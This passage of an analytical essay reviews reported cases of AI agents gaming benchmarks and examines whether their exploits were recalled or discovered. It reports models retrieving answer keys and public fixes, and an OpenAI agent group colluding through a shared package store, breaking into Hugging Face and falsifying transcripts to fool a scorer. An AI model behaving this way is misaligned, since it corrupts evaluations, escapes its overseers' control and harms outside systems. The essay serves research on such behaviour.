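METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The ordinary score, which counts every pass, gives a time horizon more than 20 times as long as the score that doesn't count cheating as success. Whatever the source of the exploits, scores no longer reflected ability on the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

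OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence cheating rates, so the comparison with other models partly reflects METR's test conditions.

### An agent that identified its own test

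In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, a case Rogero summarizes. The benchmark, BrowseComp, tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. The model identified the test from the question, then searched the internet for the answer key, which it had to decode. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures, all in independent runs.

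The individual steps are unremarkable. A student who recognizes an exam question from a past paper may well look for the mark scheme, and programmers routinely decode files with published code. But it is harder to find a precedent for the whole sequence, in which the test-taker doesn't know at first that an answer key exists. The sixteen failures also suggest that the model wasn't following a memorized procedure, though they could equally mean that it knew what to do and something blocked it.

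### Looking up the fix on SWE-bench Pro

When a coding task comes from a bug already fixed in a public repository, an agent with internet access may be able to find the fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often this happens. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. An auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the problem and everything Claude did, but not whether the attempt had passed. It judged that in 63 per cent of the successful solutions, Claude had retrieved the fix rather than derived it.

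In 57 per cent of all attempts, Opus 4.8 found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 per cent, it found the fix in the project's version history, which the benchmark had left on the machine.

Jain then repeated the test with the later history removed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor competes with the developers of the other models it tested, but its own model had the largest drop, which makes the result more credible.

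Judging by these numbers, Opus 4.8 also often looked up fixes it could have written. If 63 per cent of its successes used retrieved fixes, retrieval accounted for about 55 of the 87 points, yet blocking access to the answers lowered its score by only 14. Assuming that the restrictions changed the outcome only on tasks with retrieved fixes, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without the answer. A high exploit rate therefore doesn't mean that a model was unable to solve the tasks honestly.

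On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the restrictions lowered Opus 4.8's score more at higher effort settings, by 3.8 to 5.2 points at the three lower settings and by 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. Jain adds that attempts to cheat increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

Whether this is an exploit depends on the goal. A programmer who wants a working program would usually be pleased if the agent found the official fix. But the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can solve the problem, and a retrieved fix provides almost no evidence of that.

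The logs in these cases record the agent fetching the code, so its source is clear. The idea of looking for it needs little explanation, because programmers often check whether someone has already fixed a bug. In one task, the environment prompted the idea. The agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug with a copy of the program already installed on the machine, which dated from after the fix. When the bug didn't appear, the agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it.

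Reinforcement learning (RL) can quickly turn such lookups into a habit. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that the company's model improved by 20 per cent on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend of training, to about 64 per cent, with no matching gain on other benchmarks. The developers suspected a reward hack and found an exploit that was easy to fix. However, Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

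### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in a given program. For each task, an agent had to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting one particular flaw.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

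Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both safety organizations. They spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand full transcripts, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account.

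Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But many had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They divided up the work of defeating this check. Some tried to swap the target program for an easier one, others to alter their logs, and others to learn how the scorer worked. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even over a long run.

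The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and the evidence supports this, since agents that could already generate every flag had little use for solutions. The motive affects whether to classify the case as discovery or imitation, because looking up answers is much more common than jointly researching a hidden scorer.

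#### Where the agents' methods came from

This case has an unusually full history because OpenAI could look back through the training of the models involved. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried to get internet access through the package store, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem realized that it could use the store to contact other agents, and left a note asking for the file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own.

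After agents gained administrator access to the store, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents built a second message board in the same store, using the names of folders instead of the contents of files, which the first board had used. These agents were running an internal model that had trained while the first board existed.

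People have left messages in shared places for centuries, so the model could have got the general idea from pretraining text. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that it also learned from its own earlier training that it could use the store to reach other agents. If so, the agent that left the note in May discovered the method, or at least adapted it, and the agents in July built on what the model had learned since. A method can therefore spread through a model's behaviour by imitation even if no human ever wrote it down.

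OpenAI also found that cheating in general had increased over the training runs behind the incident, and that agents had received reward for it. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a weakness that gave it access to the original and copied the code exactly, and training reinforced this. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its interface had no way to set the time. It explored its environment, found more privileges than intended, and used them to change the time. In both cases the agent found the solution by examining its environment, and RL then made that kind of probing more common.

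Most of the 700 agents, however, discovered very little. One agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release data they shouldn't, and a second reproduced it and posted the reproduction on the message board. Hundreds of others then used it, copying text that came from other agents during the run rather than from training data. Counting participants would therefore greatly overstate how many times an agent found the exploit by itself.

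### Coding the cases

The table below places the cases on the scale from recall to discovery. As with the exploits from the RL-only study, each code is based on what people commonly do rather than on the full search protocol.

| Case | Technique | Human prior art | What was new | Likely step | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 2025 | Taking a forbidden shortcut in what seems to have been a task to speed up a program | Yes, people game speed tests | Nothing obvious | Recall or adaptation | Low |
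| Opus 4.6 on MirrorCode | Getting the grading rubric from the testing software | Yes, for stealing a mark scheme | The target | Adaptation | Low |
| Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp | Identifying the test, then finding and decoding its answer key | Yes, for each step | Probably the combination | Recombination | Medium |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden tests | Using trial submissions to reveal the tests | Yes, contestants probe hidden tests this way | The target | Adaptation | Medium |
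| GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden source code | Extracting code that contains the expected answer | Yes | The target | Recall or adaptation | Medium |
| Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | Looking up the published fix | Yes, it is everyday practice | Nothing | Recall | High |
| OpenAI agents, message board | Leaving notes in a shared package store | Yes, for hidden messages in general | The target | Adaptation | Medium |
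| OpenAI agents, unknown security flaws | Finding and exploiting flaws that the software's makers did not know about | Yes, for the types of flaw | The particular flaws | Adaptation or discovery | Low |
| OpenAI agents, the campaign as a whole | Pooling the work of hundreds of agents to defeat a scorer | Yes, for most individual steps | The combination and the target | Recombination | Medium |

The row on unknown security flaws is the hardest to classify. OpenAI describes at least one of the flaws as novel, and the company that makes the package store had to write patches, so the training text almost certainly didn't describe them. But security textbooks describe the general types, such as a system that trusts a forged credential. The agents made a discovery if the working idea is the particular flaw, but if it is the type of flaw, they applied a known idea to new software, as most human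 security researchers do when they find a flaw.

Adaptation fits slightly better than discovery, because the earlier hypothetical case of discovery, the grader seeded by file length, involved a flaw of no familiar type. But if discovery requires a new type of flaw, very few human findings in computer security would count as discoveries.

### Familiar tricks or new strategies

On one reading, frontier agents use tricks that people already know and are just more persistent than people. OpenAI's own review supports this, finding that the vast majority of cheating in training consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in version history, much like the lookups in Jain's audit. An agent could become more likely to join the message board or the attack the harder its task was and the more reasoning it had done. The agents rarely gave up, whereas a person with the same knowledge would probably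 have stopped after a few failed attempts.

The other reading is that a long enough chain of familiar steps is a new strategy. Nobody would call a won chess game a copy just because its moves were legal and mostly ordinary. The attack on Hugging Face involved stolen credentials, malicious datasets and several layers of infrastructure, and no document could have described the whole route because some of the flaws along it were unknown.

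Such a chain is more impressive if the agent gets no feedback along the way. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and at each step the agent can think of 20 plausible actions, only one of which works. There are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about ten trillion. An agent that learned only at the end whether its sequence had worked would have no realistic chance of finding the right one. But if it can tell after each step whether that step succeeded, it needs at most 20 tries per step, or 200 in all.

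Breaking into a computer system usually lets an agent see whether each step worked, since a server either returns the data or doesn't. The agents did well at this but badly with the scorer, about which they had much less information. They spent days trying to defeat a check of their transcripts that the scorer did not perform. This is consistent with agents being very good at extending a chain of known steps when they can see each one work, and much weaker at inferring things they can't test. One incident is weak evidence, but the models in the RL-only experiments also missed obvious exploits on unfamiliar tasks.

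The first reading seems closer to the truth about where the ideas come from, since almost every step in the table has human precedent and feedback can account for much of the rest. The second reading is more useful to anyone defending a system. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about in the package store on 5 and 6 July, and within three days agents had found another way through it. A list of known tricks would have included the type of flaw but not its location. Such a list helps with simple exploits like early exits, where one change to the grader blocks the exploit everywhere. It helps much less when the exploit is a route through a large system with many undiscovered flaws.

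### Selective reporting and missing records

Companies and evaluators write up the cases that surprise them, so published cases will contain more elaborate exploits than an ordinary sample would. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) provide a partial check in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* by testing many models in the same eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one setting, the model had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of the missing article. Every frontier model tested exploited its instructions at least sometimes in most of the settings.

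Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models from before and after RL for reasoning. The exploit rate was between 32 and 170 per cent higher after this training. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because the RL had used many coding tasks. The designers chose exploits that take little skill so that weaker models could use them. The results are therefore good evidence about propensity, but they can't show whether models invent exploits. Some models from before RL made too little progress in the more complicated settings to have a chance to cheat, which would exaggerate the change in propensity there.

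An agent's written reasoning often states the exploit in advance, but this doesn't show where the exploit came from. Rogero notes that 72 per cent of the exploits in Thaman's benchmark came with an explicit rationale. A sentence such as "we can skip the check" would look the same whether the model had remembered the trick or had just worked it out. People are often unsure where they got an idea, and a model has no record of which documents shaped its parameters. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also point out that models mentioned opportunities to cheat more often after RL, but may have considered them just as often before without writing it down.

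Transcripts can also be wrong about what an agent did. The Hugging Face agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make one command appear in the log while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. The falsified passages were short, so they probably don't change the overall account, but finding where an exploit first appears depends on such details.

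An agent with internet access may use an exploit that was in neither its training text nor its prompt because it read about the exploit earlier in the run. Agents in the older experiments didn't have this source. When classifying exploits, researchers should count whatever an agent reads during a run as part of the prompt. This rule is easy to apply to Jain's logs. It is harder to apply when an agent reads a general article about a type of flaw and then finds an instance of it, or when it picks up a hint from another agent.

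The largest gap is that OpenAI's review covered RL runs but did not address whether the pretraining text described similar exploits. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR thinks that to find the root causes of an incident like this one, independent investigators would need to run the models themselves, search the training data for similar incidents, and ideally retrain models with parts of the data removed. At present, only the developers can do any of this for their frontier models.
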